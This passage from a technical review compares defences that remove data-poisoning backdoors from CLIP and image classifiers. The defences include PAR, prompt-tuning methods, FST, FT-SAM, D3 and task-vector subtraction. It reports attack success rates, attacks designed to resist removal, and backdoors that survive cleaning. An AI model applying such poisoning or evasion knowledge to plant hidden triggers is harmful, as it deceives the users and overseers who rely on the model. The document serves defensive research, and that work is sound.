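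| Overlay of triangles | 48.7 / 52.9 | 10.3 / 52.9 | 91.4 / 54.6 | 15.9 / 54.9 |
| Overlay of text | 42.4 / 53.3 | 18.1 / 53.4 | 62.9 / 54.7 | 37.3 / 56.1 |
| WaNet | 0.0 / 52.9 | 0.0 / 54.4 | not tested | not tested |
| BadCLIP | 40.1 / 53.8 | 30.4 / 53.4 | 19.6 / 55.2 | 18.2 / 54.7 |

PAR matched or beat CleanCLIP on every trigger. Across the table, ASR averaged 13% on the ResNet-50 and 17% on the transformer after PAR, compared with 36% and 40% after CleanCLIP. PAR lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 to 5.4 points relative to the poisoned models.

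But PAR did not remove every backdoor. The striped patch still worked on 42.4% of images with the ResNet-50 and on half of them with the transformer, even though Singh and colleagues had used this trigger for tuning. (The preprint's opening figure swaps the ResNet-50's ASR and clean accuracy, which Singh and colleagues corrected in the published version.) The text overlay and BadCLIP also still succeeded on between 18% and 37% of images.

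Some of the differences between PAR and CleanCLIP are too small to mean much. Over three runs on the ResNet-50, the attack success rate after PAR had a standard deviation of 6.1 points for the striped patch and 3.1 for BadCLIP. The 1.4-point gap between the two methods on BadCLIP with the transformer could easily be due to chance.

PAR's advantage over CleanCLIP also depended on which target label the attacker chose. With the same striped patch on the ResNet-50, PAR left an ASR of 28.8% and CleanCLIP 72.9% when the target was "strawberry", a gap of 44 points. When the target was "refrigerator", PAR left 34.4% and CleanCLIP 37.7%, a gap of 3 points. Removal was easier for both methods when fewer examples were poisoned. When 0.25% of the training pairs carried the striped patch instead of 0.5%, PAR left 19% and CleanCLIP 40%.

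### When the target is no longer the first choice

On ImageNet, an attack succeeds only if the target class ranks above the 999 others. In the retrieval test on MSCOCO (COCO), a target caption only has to rank in the top five. By that measure, the triangle trigger on ViT-B/32 remained almost fully effective after PAR. Its ASR was 91.5% on COCO, compared with 98.5% after CleanCLIP, but 15.9% on ImageNet. The trigger still moved images close to banana captions, but on ImageNet another class was usually closer.

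Singh and colleagues also report how often the model ranks a correct caption first, for clean photographs and for triggered ones. The triggered figure is their closest measure to robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that a model gets right. The table gives some of their figures, in percent, for models cleaned with PAR.

| Encoder and trigger | ASR, ImageNet | ASR, COCO | Correct caption first, clean | Correct caption first, triggered |
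|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, overlay of noise | 0.0 | 1.6 | 44.9 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-50, overlay of stripes | 0.1 | 5.0 | 44.0 | 27.9 |
| ResNet-50, WaNet | 0.0 | 2.3 | 45.3 | 24.7 |
| ResNet-50, patch of stripes | 42.4 | 20.9 | 44.7 | 21.8 |
| ViT-B/32, overlay of stripes | 0.1 | 1.7 | 39.9 | 36.6 |
| ViT-B/32, overlay of text | 37.3 | 45.4 | 45.2 | 18.3 |
| ViT-B/32, overlay of triangles | 15.9 | 91.5 | 43.4 | 2.1 |

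The cleaned transformer found the right caption for only 2.1% of photographs with triangles, barely better than the poisoned model, which found none. The striped overlay had a milder effect on the ResNet-50. After PAR it hardly ever produced the target, but it still cut correct retrieval from 44.0% to 27.9%. Part of that drop may be unrelated to the backdoor, because an overlay or a warp makes any photograph harder to recognise. Testing a model that never had a backdoor on the same triggered photographs would show how large that part is.

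### How much the loss contributes

PAR differs from CleanCLIP in its loss, schedule and augmentations, so the comparison above doesn't show which of them removes the backdoor. Two further experiments help separate their effects.

In the first, Singh and colleagues ran PAR's loss on the ResNet-50 with CleanCLIP's learning-rate schedule. The striped patch then had an ASR of 51.5%, compared with 62.3% after CleanCLIP, and the striped overlay had an ASR of 25.4%, compared with 61.8%. PAR therefore had a clear advantage on the overlay even without its special schedule, and its clean accuracy was also two points higher. The 11-point gap on the patch is less than twice the standard deviation between PAR runs.

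In Singh and colleagues' results for the striped overlay, switching from an ordinary schedule to PAR's, with the loss unchanged, lowered ASR from 25.4% to 0.1% and clean accuracy by 1.6 points. This seems to contradict their conclusion that the schedule has little effect on performance.

The second experiment varied the augmentations, again for the striped overlay on the ResNet-50.

| Augmentations in PAR | ASR | Clean accuracy |
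|---|---|---|
| CutOut | 18.7% | 52.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.2% | 50.9% |
| CutOut and uniform noise | 1.0% | 50.7% |
| CutOut and Gaussian noise | 0.1% | 53.5% |

Adding noise brought ASR down from 18.7% to 1% or less. This result complicates the claim that PAR has no bias towards particular triggers. When PAR adds noise to a photograph, it keeps the true caption. If the noise partly activates the backdoor, PAR trains with the contrastive loss on something close to a triggered image with the correct caption, an example that a defender normally can't make. One-pixel stripes in random colours, mixed faintly into the image, resemble noise more than triangles or letters do. That could explain why PAR removed the striped-overlay backdoor almost perfectly on both encoders but left ASR at 10 to 37% for the triangles and the text.

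The striped patch fits this explanation less well, since it has the same random stripes and survived best of all on ImageNet. But the patch shows its stripes at full strength, while the overlay gives them a weight of only 3%, so mild noise may resemble the overlay but not the patch. Singh and colleagues don't report a run without augmentation, which would show how much the distance term achieves alone. Still, CutOut without noise left far less of the striped overlay backdoor than CleanCLIP did, at nearly the same accuracy, so noise can't explain the whole advantage.

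### Raising the threshold

A defender who wants a lower ASR can raise *τ*. Singh and colleagues tried this on ViT-B/32 for the two triggers with the worst results. The required mean cosine is calculated from *τ*, and the other figures are in percent.

| Trigger | *τ* | Mean cosine | ASR, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | ASR, COCO | Clean retrieval, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of stripes | 2.15 | −0.075 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
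| Patch of stripes | 2.25 | −0.125 | 44.2 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 68.6 |
| Patch of stripes | 2.3 | −0.15 | 40.6 | 52.3 | 42.3 | 65.0 |
| Overlay of triangles | 2.15 | −0.075 | 15.6 | 54.9 | 91.5 | 70.2 |
| Overlay of triangles | 2.25 | −0.125 | 14.7 | 54.4 | 94.0 | 68.3 |
| Overlay of triangles | 2.3 | −0.15 | 12.1 | 53.8 | 89.2 | 67.6 |

For the striped patch, raising *τ* from 2.15 to 2.3 lowered ASR by 9.5 points, clean accuracy by 2.1 and retrieval performance by 4.5. For the triangles, it made almost no difference to the attack on retrieval, so moving the embeddings further in this way does not fix that failure. One possible reason, from the rotation argument, is that embeddings can move further from their old positions without changing their relation to the captions.

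PAR worked better on the ResNet-50. Singh and colleagues plot ASR against clean accuracy for a range of thresholds *τ*, and at high thresholds PAR removed the striped-patch backdoor completely. CleanCLIP's ASR stays high throughout the same plot, but its curve varies only the weight *λ* and omits the higher learning rate that had cut its ASR on this patch to 16.8%. The plot therefore exaggerates PAR's advantage over a well-tuned CleanCLIP, though it does show that *τ* works as a control on this encoder.

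A real defender can't measure ASR, so they don't know when to stop raising *τ*. The default of 2.15 is a reasonable starting point only to the extent that other backdoors behave like those in the table.

### Larger and differently trained models

Singh and colleagues also tested a larger transformer, ViT-L/14, at a higher image resolution. Planting the backdoor in it took twice the share of poisoned examples and eight training passes instead of five. They then tested SigLIP, an image-text model that classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not, rather than picking the right caption from a batch. Because SigLIP's loss has a different scale, they raised *τ* to 3.4, which sets a target mean cosine of −0.7, and did not search for the best value. The table gives ImageNet ASR first and clean accuracy second, both in percent.

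| Model and trigger | Poisoned | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, patch of stripes | 100.0 / 73.5 | 84.5 / 68.7 | 0.0 / 65.8 |
| ViT-L/14, overlay of text | 99.3 / 73.7 | 83.4 / 68.9 | 17.0 / 65.2 |
| SigLIP, patch of stripes | 99.8 / 74.8 | 56.8 / 70.2 | 36.6 / 70.1 |
| SigLIP, overlay of text | 99.4 / 74.7 | 87.6 / 68.4 | 30.9 / 69.3 |

On ViT-L/14, PAR removed the backdoor triggered by the striped patch, which had survived on both smaller encoders. Clean accuracy fell by about eight points, compared with just under five for CleanCLIP. The two methods are therefore no longer being compared at equal accuracy, although Singh and colleagues call PAR's degradation marginal. The same threshold evidently had a stronger effect on the larger model, which may explain some of the better removal.

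On SigLIP, ImageNet accuracy does not reflect a large loss in retrieval performance. With the striped patch as the trigger, PAR lowered clean retrieval on COCO from 85.0% to 74.4%, while CleanCLIP lowered it to 80.4%. The retrieval ASR was nearly the same, at 60.1% after PAR and 61.8% after CleanCLIP. CleanCLIP was therefore the better choice against this trigger for image search with SigLIP.

Almost all of these experiments added the backdoor by fine-tuning a well-trained model for a few epochs. An attacker who poisons web data would instead plant it during the original training, which might make it harder to remove. Singh and colleagues tested this case once, by training a CLIP model from scratch on a million pairs, 0.05% of them poisoned with the noise overlay. PAR reduced the ASR from 91.3% to zero and raised clean accuracy from 5.9% to 6.1%. The result is encouraging, but a model with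 such low accuracy is a weak test of whether PAR preserves accuracy, and noise overlays are the triggers that PAR removes most easily.

### Poisoning a cleaned model again

PAR might fail if another, equally good but poisoned model lay at the right distance from the one being cleaned. To test this, Singh and colleagues poisoned a model with the striped overlay, cleaned it with PAR, poisoned the cleaned model again and ran PAR a second time. The first poisoned model was a possible solution to the second run because it matched images and captions well and its embeddings were far from those of the re-poisoned model.

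| Stage | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First poisoning | 98.6% | 58.6% |
| After PAR | 0.1% | 53.5% |
| Second poisoning | 98.0% | 53.7% |
| After PAR again | 0.1% | 48.2% |

The second run did not lead back to the original poisoned model. This supports the view that training avoids the bad solutions the objective allows, at least for this trigger. It is weak evidence of how PAR would fare against a determined attacker, because the second poisoning used the same general procedure as the first and was not designed to resist PAR, and the striped overlay was already one of PAR's easiest cases.

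The accuracy column shows that each run of PAR also lowered accuracy by more than five points, and the model ended 10.4 points below where it began. The second poisoning did not restore the accuracy lost in the first cleaning. Someone who applied PAR to every downloaded model, or repeatedly to the same one, would lose accuracy each time.

### PAR in a later comparison

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), which introduces a defence called CLIPGuard, uses PAR as a baseline. It tested four older attacks, including BadNets and Blended, on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was above 98%. PAR lowered it to 35.65%, compared with 50.48% for CleanCLIP, 24.19% for CleanerCLIP and 23.48% for ABD. CLIPGuard often lowered the rate to below 5% on individual attacks.

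These figures are much worse for PAR than those of Singh and colleagues, who found an ASR of at most 6.3% for noise patches and noise overlays. The gap has several possible causes. Random guessing among ten classes gives an ASR of 10%, and two of the four attacks, a physical trigger and a label-consistent one, were not in the original tests. CLIPGuard's developers also had no particular reason to find the best settings for PAR, just as Singh and colleagues had none for CleanCLIP. Both comparisons put PAR ahead of CleanCLIP, which makes that ranking more credible, but their results differ much more on how much of a backdoor PAR leaves behind.

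### Repelling features with a few trained prompts

PAR retrains both encoders in full and needs a large cleaning set. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar push to far fewer parameters. Visual prompt tuning adds a small number of trainable vectors, called prompts, to the inputs of an image transformer's layers and freezes the original weights. The repulsive version, RVPT, trains 0.27% of the model's parameters on 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 images for ImageNet.

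RVPT combines the ordinary classification loss with a feature-repelling loss, which pushes the model's internal features away from those it produced without the prompts. Training preserves the features that help identify the class, because losing them would raise the classification loss. The other features, including those that respond to a trigger, can change without raising it.

Zhang and colleagues base this on the observation that CLIP encodes many details of an image that don't help with a given classification task, so small changes to the input can move its embeddings a long way. They call the ability to withstand such changes perturbation resistivity and treat it as a proxy for resistance to backdoors. Ordinary visual prompt tuning, without the repelling loss, left the embeddings highly sensitive.

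Against BadCLIP on ImageNet, RVPT left an ASR of 2.76% and a clean accuracy of 61.81%. PAR did much worse against BadCLIP, with an ASR of 18 to 30% and an accuracy of 53 to 55%, but it doesn't use ImageNet labels and has to preserve a general model, whereas RVPT trains on those labels and is then tested on ImageNet. By design, RVPT discards information that doesn't help with the chosen classes, but a user searching for images by free text may need that information.

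The rotation loophole in PAR's loss is harder to exploit in RVPT, which trains only the image side and keeps the embeddings of the class names fixed. If the final image embeddings all rotated, they would no longer match the class names, and the classification loss would rise. This rules out the most obvious way of satisfying the objective without removing the backdoor. It doesn't guarantee removal, because both losses are still computed only on clean images.

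### Changing only the class descriptions

In *Neural Antidote*, Kong and colleagues propose class-wise prompt tuning, which keeps all of CLIP's weights frozen. The method first constructs a simulated trigger, an artificial change to the input that misleads the poisoned model much as the real trigger would. It then replaces the fixed words around each class name with trainable vectors and adjusts them until the model correctly labels both clean images and images with the simulated trigger.

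Across seven attacks on a ResNet-50, this lowered the average ASR from 85.17% to 0.39%, while average clean accuracy went from 58.87% to 58.86%. Kong and colleagues also tested CleanCLIP, which left an average ASR of 14.6% on the older attacks that put a trigger only in the image. On these numbers, class-wise prompt tuning removes more of the backdoor than PAR does, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but it relies on the simulated trigger being close enough to the real one.

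The method loses little clean accuracy because it leaves the image encoder unchanged, but this also limits what it achieves. A triggered photograph has the same embedding after the defence as before it. The defence moves only the embeddings of the class descriptions, so that the target's is no longer the nearest to the photograph's. Anyone who uses the image encoder with newly written captions, for retrieval or for a different set of classes, still has the original backdoor.

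## Moving the weights away from the poisoned model

PAR specifies how far a model's embeddings must move, but not which weights must change to move them. Other methods move the weights directly. Some move them away from the old classifier or as far as possible from the starting point. Others move them towards a region where nearby weights also work well, or in the opposite direction to an estimate of the backdoor. Most of this work uses small image classifiers, which have a fixed list of labels and no text encoder.

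### Feature shift tuning

An image classifier consists of a feature extractor with weights *θ*, which turns an image *x* into a vector of features *φ*(*θ*; *x*), and a linear classifier with weights *w*, which turns the features into a score for each class. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, poisoned different shares of CIFAR-10 and then retrained either the whole network or only the linear classifier on clean images. Both kinds of retraining worked when at least 10% of the images were poisoned, but failed at 1%, where BadNets kept an ASR of 100% after they retrained only the linear classifier and 99.8% after they retrained the whole network.

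Their maps of the features suggest why. With 10% of the images poisoned by Blended, triggered images formed a cluster of their own, but with 1% they lay among the real images of the target class. A new linear classifier can't fix the 1% case until the features change, because if it labels the real target images correctly, it will give the triggered images among them the same label.

But fine-tuning isn't reliable even at a high poisoning rate. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a network with 10% Blended poisoning and still measured an ASR of 96.1%. For CLIP, the relationship was reversed, and both CleanCLIP and PAR removed backdoors more easily when fewer examples carried the trigger.

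Feature shift tuning (FST) makes the features move by replacing the classifier that reads them. It starts with random values for *w*, keeps the poisoned extractor and solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(w^{\top}\phi(\theta;x),\,y)\big] + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert_2 = \lVert w^{\text{ori}}\rVert_2$$

where *w*ᵒʳⁱ is the poisoned model's classifier. The gradient of the inner product with respect to *w* is simply *w*ᵒʳⁱ, so every training step subtracts a small fixed multiple of the old classifier from the new one. After each step, the method rescales *w* to its required length. Without this constraint, the penalty could fall without limit as *w* grew, and it would swamp the classification loss.

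The penalty affects the extractor only indirectly. It turns the classifier's weights away from their old direction, and the extractor then changes as training lowers the classification loss. Min and colleagues would have preferred to push the features of triggered inputs away directly, but a defender can't compute those features without the trigger, so the method uses the old classifier's weights as a proxy.

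The table gives their average ASR, then their average clean accuracy, both in percent. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs. The Tiny ImageNet model is a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and the other two are ResNet-18s.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 87.8 / 94.1 | 82.1 / 97.4 | 95.4 / 85.2 |
| New random classifier, frozen; extractor trained | 11.8 / 91.5 | 43.9 / 95.2 | 0.0 / 71.5 |
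| New random classifier; everything trained | 43.9 / 93.4 | 67.0 / 97.3 | 1.9 / 80.4 |
| FST | 0.5 / 93.1 | 0.4 / 96.2 | 0.2 / 79.7 |

The penalty was decisive on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but mattered much less on Tiny ImageNet. Min and colleagues set *α* to 0.001 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.2 on CIFAR-10, and a new classifier without any penalty already reduced the ASR to 1.9%. The new classifier also accounted for most of the 5.5 points of clean accuracy that FST lost. That loss probably comes from refitting a pretrained transformer on 5% of the training set, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that it is a concern for larger models.

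FST also worked against Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep triggered features close to clean ones, and reduced its ASR to 1.4% on CIFAR-10. Ten passes over the data were enough, and the overall ASR stayed below 2% with only 50 clean images.

The method failed at first on VGG19-BN, an older network whose classifier has more than one linear layer. Changing only the last of these layers left the backdoor in place, but the method worked when Min and colleagues applied it to the whole classifier. One likely reason is that the other linear layers could adapt to the new last layer, so the features below them didn't have to change.

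### Training against the worst nearby weights

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) is a training method that lowers the loss at nearby weights as well as at the current ones. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, adapted it to backdoor removal and called the result FT-SAM. They started by measuring how much each neuron in a network's last convolutional layer changed its activation when they added the trigger to an image. Neurons that reacted strongly tended to have large weights. A defender can't measure the reaction but can see the weights, so FT-SAM perturbs large weights more than small ones:

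$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon),\qquad T_w=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,\ldots,|w_d|)$$

Here *ε* is the perturbation, *ρ* limits its size and 𝓛 is the loss on clean images. Each training step has two parts:

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)}{\lVert T_w\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)\rVert_2},\qquad\quad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon)$$

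The first part moves the weights to roughly the point of highest loss within the limit. The second computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights, with learning rate *η*. For two weights of 10 and 1 with equal gradients and *ρ* = 0.5, the perturbations are 4.98 and 0.05, or about half of the large weight and a twentieth of the small one.

Plain fine-tuning stalls because the gradients at the poisoned weights are small. If the network relies on a few neurons with large weights, perturbing those weights raises the clean loss, so the gradient at the perturbed point is no longer small. Training can reduce that loss by shrinking the large weights, which also shrinks their perturbations, and by relying on more neurons. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that FT-SAM lowered weight norms throughout the layer, most of all for the neurons with the largest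 norms, while plain fine-tuning barely changed them.

FT-SAM still computes its gradients only from clean images, so it can change a neuron that responds to the trigger only if that neuron also responds to clean images. In the two-weight banana classifier described earlier, the clean gradient on the trigger's weight is zero whatever values the weights take, so FT-SAM would leave that weight at 10.

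Using 5% of CIFAR-10 as the cleaning set, Zhu and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of ten attacks from 95.7% to 2.5%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 38.8%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1%, but only because two of the attacks had damaged their models and fine-tuning repaired them. For the other eight, it fell by about half a point. On Tiny ImageNet, ASR fell from 89.6% to 1.2% and clean accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%. With 1% of CIFAR-10 as the cleaning set, ASR was at most 5% for every attack.

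Those tests used a 10% poisoning rate where the attack allowed it. Min and colleagues tested a simplified version of FT-SAM at rates of 5% and below. The average ASR was 22.1% on CIFAR-10, where they used a larger *ρ* than Zhu and colleagues, and 58.5% on Tiny ImageNet, where they used a smaller one. They wrote their version before the original code was public, so some of the gap may come from the implementation. The gap is also consistent with their finding that low poisoning rates make backdoors in image classifiers harder to remove.

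### Going as far as possible: D3

Distance-driven detoxification, or D3, starts from the observation by Wei and colleagues that fine-tuning moves in a useful direction but stops too early. It makes distance the goal and treats clean performance as a condition:

$$\max_{\theta}\; d(\theta,\theta_{\text{init}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le\epsilon$$

In D3, *ε* is a limit on the clean loss. The default of 0.1 corresponds to the model typically giving the correct label a probability of about 90%.

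The problem can't be solved directly in this form, for three reasons. A model that travels far on a small cleaning set may overfit it, so D3 measures distance only in the linear layers. A model could also gain distance by multiplying those weights by a constant, which wouldn't change its choice of label, so D3 holds their overall size fixed. Finally, enforcing the condition exactly would be too expensive, and D3 replaces it with a penalty:

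$$\min_{\theta}\; -\,d(\theta_s,\theta_{\text{init},s}) + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}(\theta)-\epsilon\big)$$

where *θ*ₛ stands for the weights of the linear layers and 𝓛_cl for the clean loss. As long as the clean loss is below *ε*, the only gradient pushes the weights away from their starting point. Above *ε*, the penalty pushes back. After every step the method restores the required size of *θ*ₛ.

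The table compares three methods in Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, again with ASR first and clean accuracy second. The LF attack uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern as its trigger. The last column shows the average over seven attacks.

| Method | Blended | LF | SSBA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 99.9 / 93.5 | 99.3 / 93.2 | 97.9 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 96.1 / 92.8 | 78.4 / 92.4 | 74.8 / 92.1 | 38.9 / 92.1 |
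| FT-SAM | 11.6 / 92.7 | 6.9 / 92.7 | 3.2 / 92.1 | 3.9 / 92.5 |
| D3 | 0.2 / 92.3 | 1.3 / 92.4 | 0.8 / 91.9 | 0.5 / 91.9 |

D3 was on average about half a point less accurate than FT-SAM, though this average could hide a larger loss on a single class. It removed most of the backdoor effect that FT-SAM had left. With a poisoning rate of 1%, D3 also brought the ASR below 1.5% for BadNets, Blended and LF.

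The weight *λ* sets how strongly D3 protects clean accuracy. Averaged over BadNets, Blended and WaNet, the results were as follows.

| *λ* | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 90.0% |
| 10 (default) | 0.3% | 92.1% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 92.4% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 | 9.4% | 92.5% |

Raising *λ* from 30 to 40 hardly changed accuracy, but the success rate of the Blended attack rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Without the trigger, a defender can measure only clean accuracy, and tuning *λ* on it would lead them to choose the least effective of these settings for removing the backdoor.

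Moving the weights can also reverse the trigger's effect instead of removing it, as the two-weight classifier shows. The classifier starts at *w*₁ = 4 and *w*₂ = 10, where *w*₂ carries the backdoor. If the length of this weight vector stays fixed and the clean loss may not exceed 0.1, the solution farthest from the start is *w*₁ ≈ 2.25 and *w*₂ ≈ −10.5. An apple with the trigger now scores −12.8, so the backdoor no longer works and ASR is zero. But a banana with the trigger scores −8.3, so the model classifies it as not a banana. ASR doesn't detect this error because it counts only the target label. In Wei and colleagues' map of a network cleaned of BadNets, triggered images had returned to the clusters of their true classes, so a real network doesn't have to overshoot like this.

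Wei and colleagues also tested an attack aimed at this family of defences. They trained the poisoned model with SAM, so that its loss was already low at nearby weights and the backdoor was harder to remove. As they increased SAM's perturbation budget from 1 to 3, the ASR of Blended after FT-SAM rose from 72.7% to 91.9%. After FST it rose from 3.6% to 12.6%, and after D3 from 0.1% to 2.7%. FT-SAM depends on perturbed weights having a high loss, and the attacker's training had already lowered it. CleanCLIP failed for a similar reason on models whose pretraining had already minimised the self-supervised loss that CleanCLIP uses. FST and D3 push the weights away from their old values whether or not the loss is flat, which would explain why the ASR stayed lower after them, though Wei and colleagues designed this test with D3 in mind.

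### Distance in weights and distance in embeddings

FST and D3 are more alike than their descriptions suggest. If the old and new classifier weights have the same length *C*, then

$$\lVert w-w^{\text{ori}}\rVert^2 = 2C^2 - 2\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$$

so making FST's inner product smaller is the same as making D3's distance larger. What differs is the starting point and the treatment of clean loss. FST begins with a random classifier and keeps reducing the clean loss throughout. D3 begins at the poisoned weights and ignores the clean loss while it is below the limit.

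D3 also nearly swaps PAR's objective and constraint. PAR lowers the clean loss while requiring a minimum distance, whereas D3 increases the distance while limiting the clean loss. D3's limit is easier for a defender to set because a clean loss of 0.1 is easier to interpret than a squared embedding distance of 2.15, but neither number indicates how much of the backdoor remains.

A distance between embeddings guarantees that the model's outputs on clean images have changed, although a rotation can increase PAR's distance without changing any comparison between an image and a caption. A distance between weights can grow without any change in the outputs. For example, a network with one input and two hidden neurons, with incoming weights 3 and 1 and outgoing weights 2 and 5, outputs 2·3*x* + 5·1*x* = 11*x* for a positive input *x*. Swapping the two neurons gives incoming weights 1 and 3 and outgoing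 weights 5 and 2, and the output is still 11*x*. The swap moves the weights by √26 ≈ 5.1, which is most of their total length of 6.2.

Such a swap in the last hidden layer would satisfy D3's objective, because it changes the linear layer while preserving its size, the clean loss and the backdoor. Gradient descent is unlikely to find an exact swap, because half-swapped networks usually work badly, and D3's low ASRs suggest that it didn't. The problem would be more serious if D3 were applied to CLIP, because the shared rotation that satisfies PAR's loss would also move both encoders' final linear layers far from their old values without changing their size. Unlike a swap, a rotation can happen gradually without raising the loss. An ordinary classifier is better protected, because its feature extractor would have to undo any rotation of the final linear layer.

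The direction in which the weights move also affects how long a removal lasts. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained models on a few poisoned examples after applying FST and FT-SAM, and found that the backdoors quickly returned. They attribute this to the weights moving too little along one particular path away from the poisoned model.

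### Subtracting the backdoor

A defender who knew which direction in weight space produced the backdoor could move the model the opposite way. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, estimate that direction with task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before it is fine-tuned on a task:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}$$

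Adding a multiple of *τ* to a model tends to strengthen the skill, and subtracting it tends to remove the skill. Abdelraheem and colleagues apply this to the backdoor and call their method TBAR. They fine-tune the poisoned model *θ*_b a little further on triggered images with the attacker's target, which strengthens the backdoor, and then subtract the resulting change:

$$\hat\tau_t=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha\,\hat\tau_t$$

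A search on a validation set determines *α*.

The two-weight classifier again makes a convenient example. Its poisoned weights are (4, 10), and an apple with the trigger has a score of −4 + 10 = 6. Training on triggered apples labelled "banana" lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount. Suppose the weights reach (3.9, 10.1), so the task vector is (−0.1, 0.1). With *α* = 40, subtraction gives

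$$(4,\,10) - 40\times(-0.1,\;0.1) = (8,\,6)$$

The triggered apple's score is now −8 + 6 = −2, and the probability of "banana" falls from 99.8% to 12%. Ordinary apples and bananas have scores of −8 and 8, so the model still classifies them correctly. The poisoned model already fits the triggered examples, so the extra training changes its weights only slightly. A small change is enough to give a direction, and *α* sets how far the weights move along it.

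A poor estimate of the task vector can be worse than none. If the estimate had been (0.05, 0.1), the triggered apple's score would reach zero only at *α* = 120. The weights would then be (−2, −2), and the model would get every clean photograph wrong.

Whether subtraction works therefore depends on how well the backdoor's direction separates from everything else the model has learned. Abdelraheem and colleagues hypothesise that the two are *disentangled*. With *τ*_c for the direction of clean training and *τ*_t for that of the backdoor, this means

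$$f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)=\begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean}\\ f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ has the trigger}\end{cases}$$

They measured how often the two sides predicted different labels and found little disagreement over a wide range of *α*_c and *α*_t. Part of this result follows from how they defined *τ*_c, as whatever remained after subtracting enough of the trigger vector to bring ASR to zero. Agreement on clean images is therefore partly the same finding as the cleaned model keeping its accuracy. The agreement on triggered images is more informative because it means adding the trigger vector to the original, unpoisoned CLIP gives it the backdoor.

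The first tests of TBAR used the real trigger on CLIP image encoders, each fine-tuned on a single dataset. With 2,000 triggered examples, the attack success rate fell below 2% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet on all three datasets, and the models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy on average. That 96% includes accuracy CLIP already had before fine-tuning. On ImageNet with BadNets, fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 67.2%, and TBAR lowered it to 63.9%. The model kept 95% of its fine-tuned accuracy but lost over two-fifths of the gain from fine-tuning.

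Abdelraheem and colleagues also took trigger vectors from a poisoned ImageNet model and subtracted them from models poisoned with the same trigger on other datasets. ASR fell to about 5% or less, even on SUN397, a scene dataset where the attack used a different target label. The vector seems to capture the response to the trigger more than the particular label. However, subtracting it sometimes reduced clean accuracy sharply, from 74.8% to 62.9% for Blended on SUN397.

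### When the defender has to estimate the trigger

Without the real trigger, TBAR needs a substitute. Abdelraheem and colleagues find one with DECREE, which searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model give different images similar embeddings. They add this pattern to clean images and treat whichever of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the poisoned model chooses as the target. They then use the pattern and the class name to build captioned examples, and compute the task vector from those examples.

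Choosing *α* is harder in this case because the defender can only measure the substitute's ASR. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the real ASR kept falling after the substitute had stopped working, so they raise *α* for about ten more steps unless clean accuracy drops below a set minimum.

The table gives ImageNet ASR, then clean accuracy, for a CLIP ViT-B/32 poisoned with 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs. Gradient ascent, the comparison method, trains the model to increase its loss on the triggered examples.

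| Method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 84.5 / 61.7 | 99.7 / 61.4 | 93.1 / 61.3 |
| CleanCLIP | 4.1 / 51.4 | 0.1 / 51.0 | 0.0 / 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent, real trigger | 8.0 / 59.9 | 0.0 / 59.9 | 0.0 / 58.7 |
| TBAR, real trigger | 0.4 / 59.3 | 0.1 / 60.5 | 0.1 / 60.1 |
| Gradient ascent, estimated trigger | 8.3 / 60.4 | 76.4 / 56.9 | 35.7 / 60.2 |
| TBAR, estimated trigger | 0.3 / 60.3 | 0.9 / 55.6 | 0.6 / 56.9 |

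With the real trigger, TBAR lowered accuracy by one to two and a half points. With an estimated trigger, it still removed all three backdoors, but accuracy fell by four to six points for Blended and WaNet. Gradient ascent was much more sensitive to errors in the estimate. Its accuracy also fell sharply after the first one or two passes over the data, while TBAR's stayed steady.

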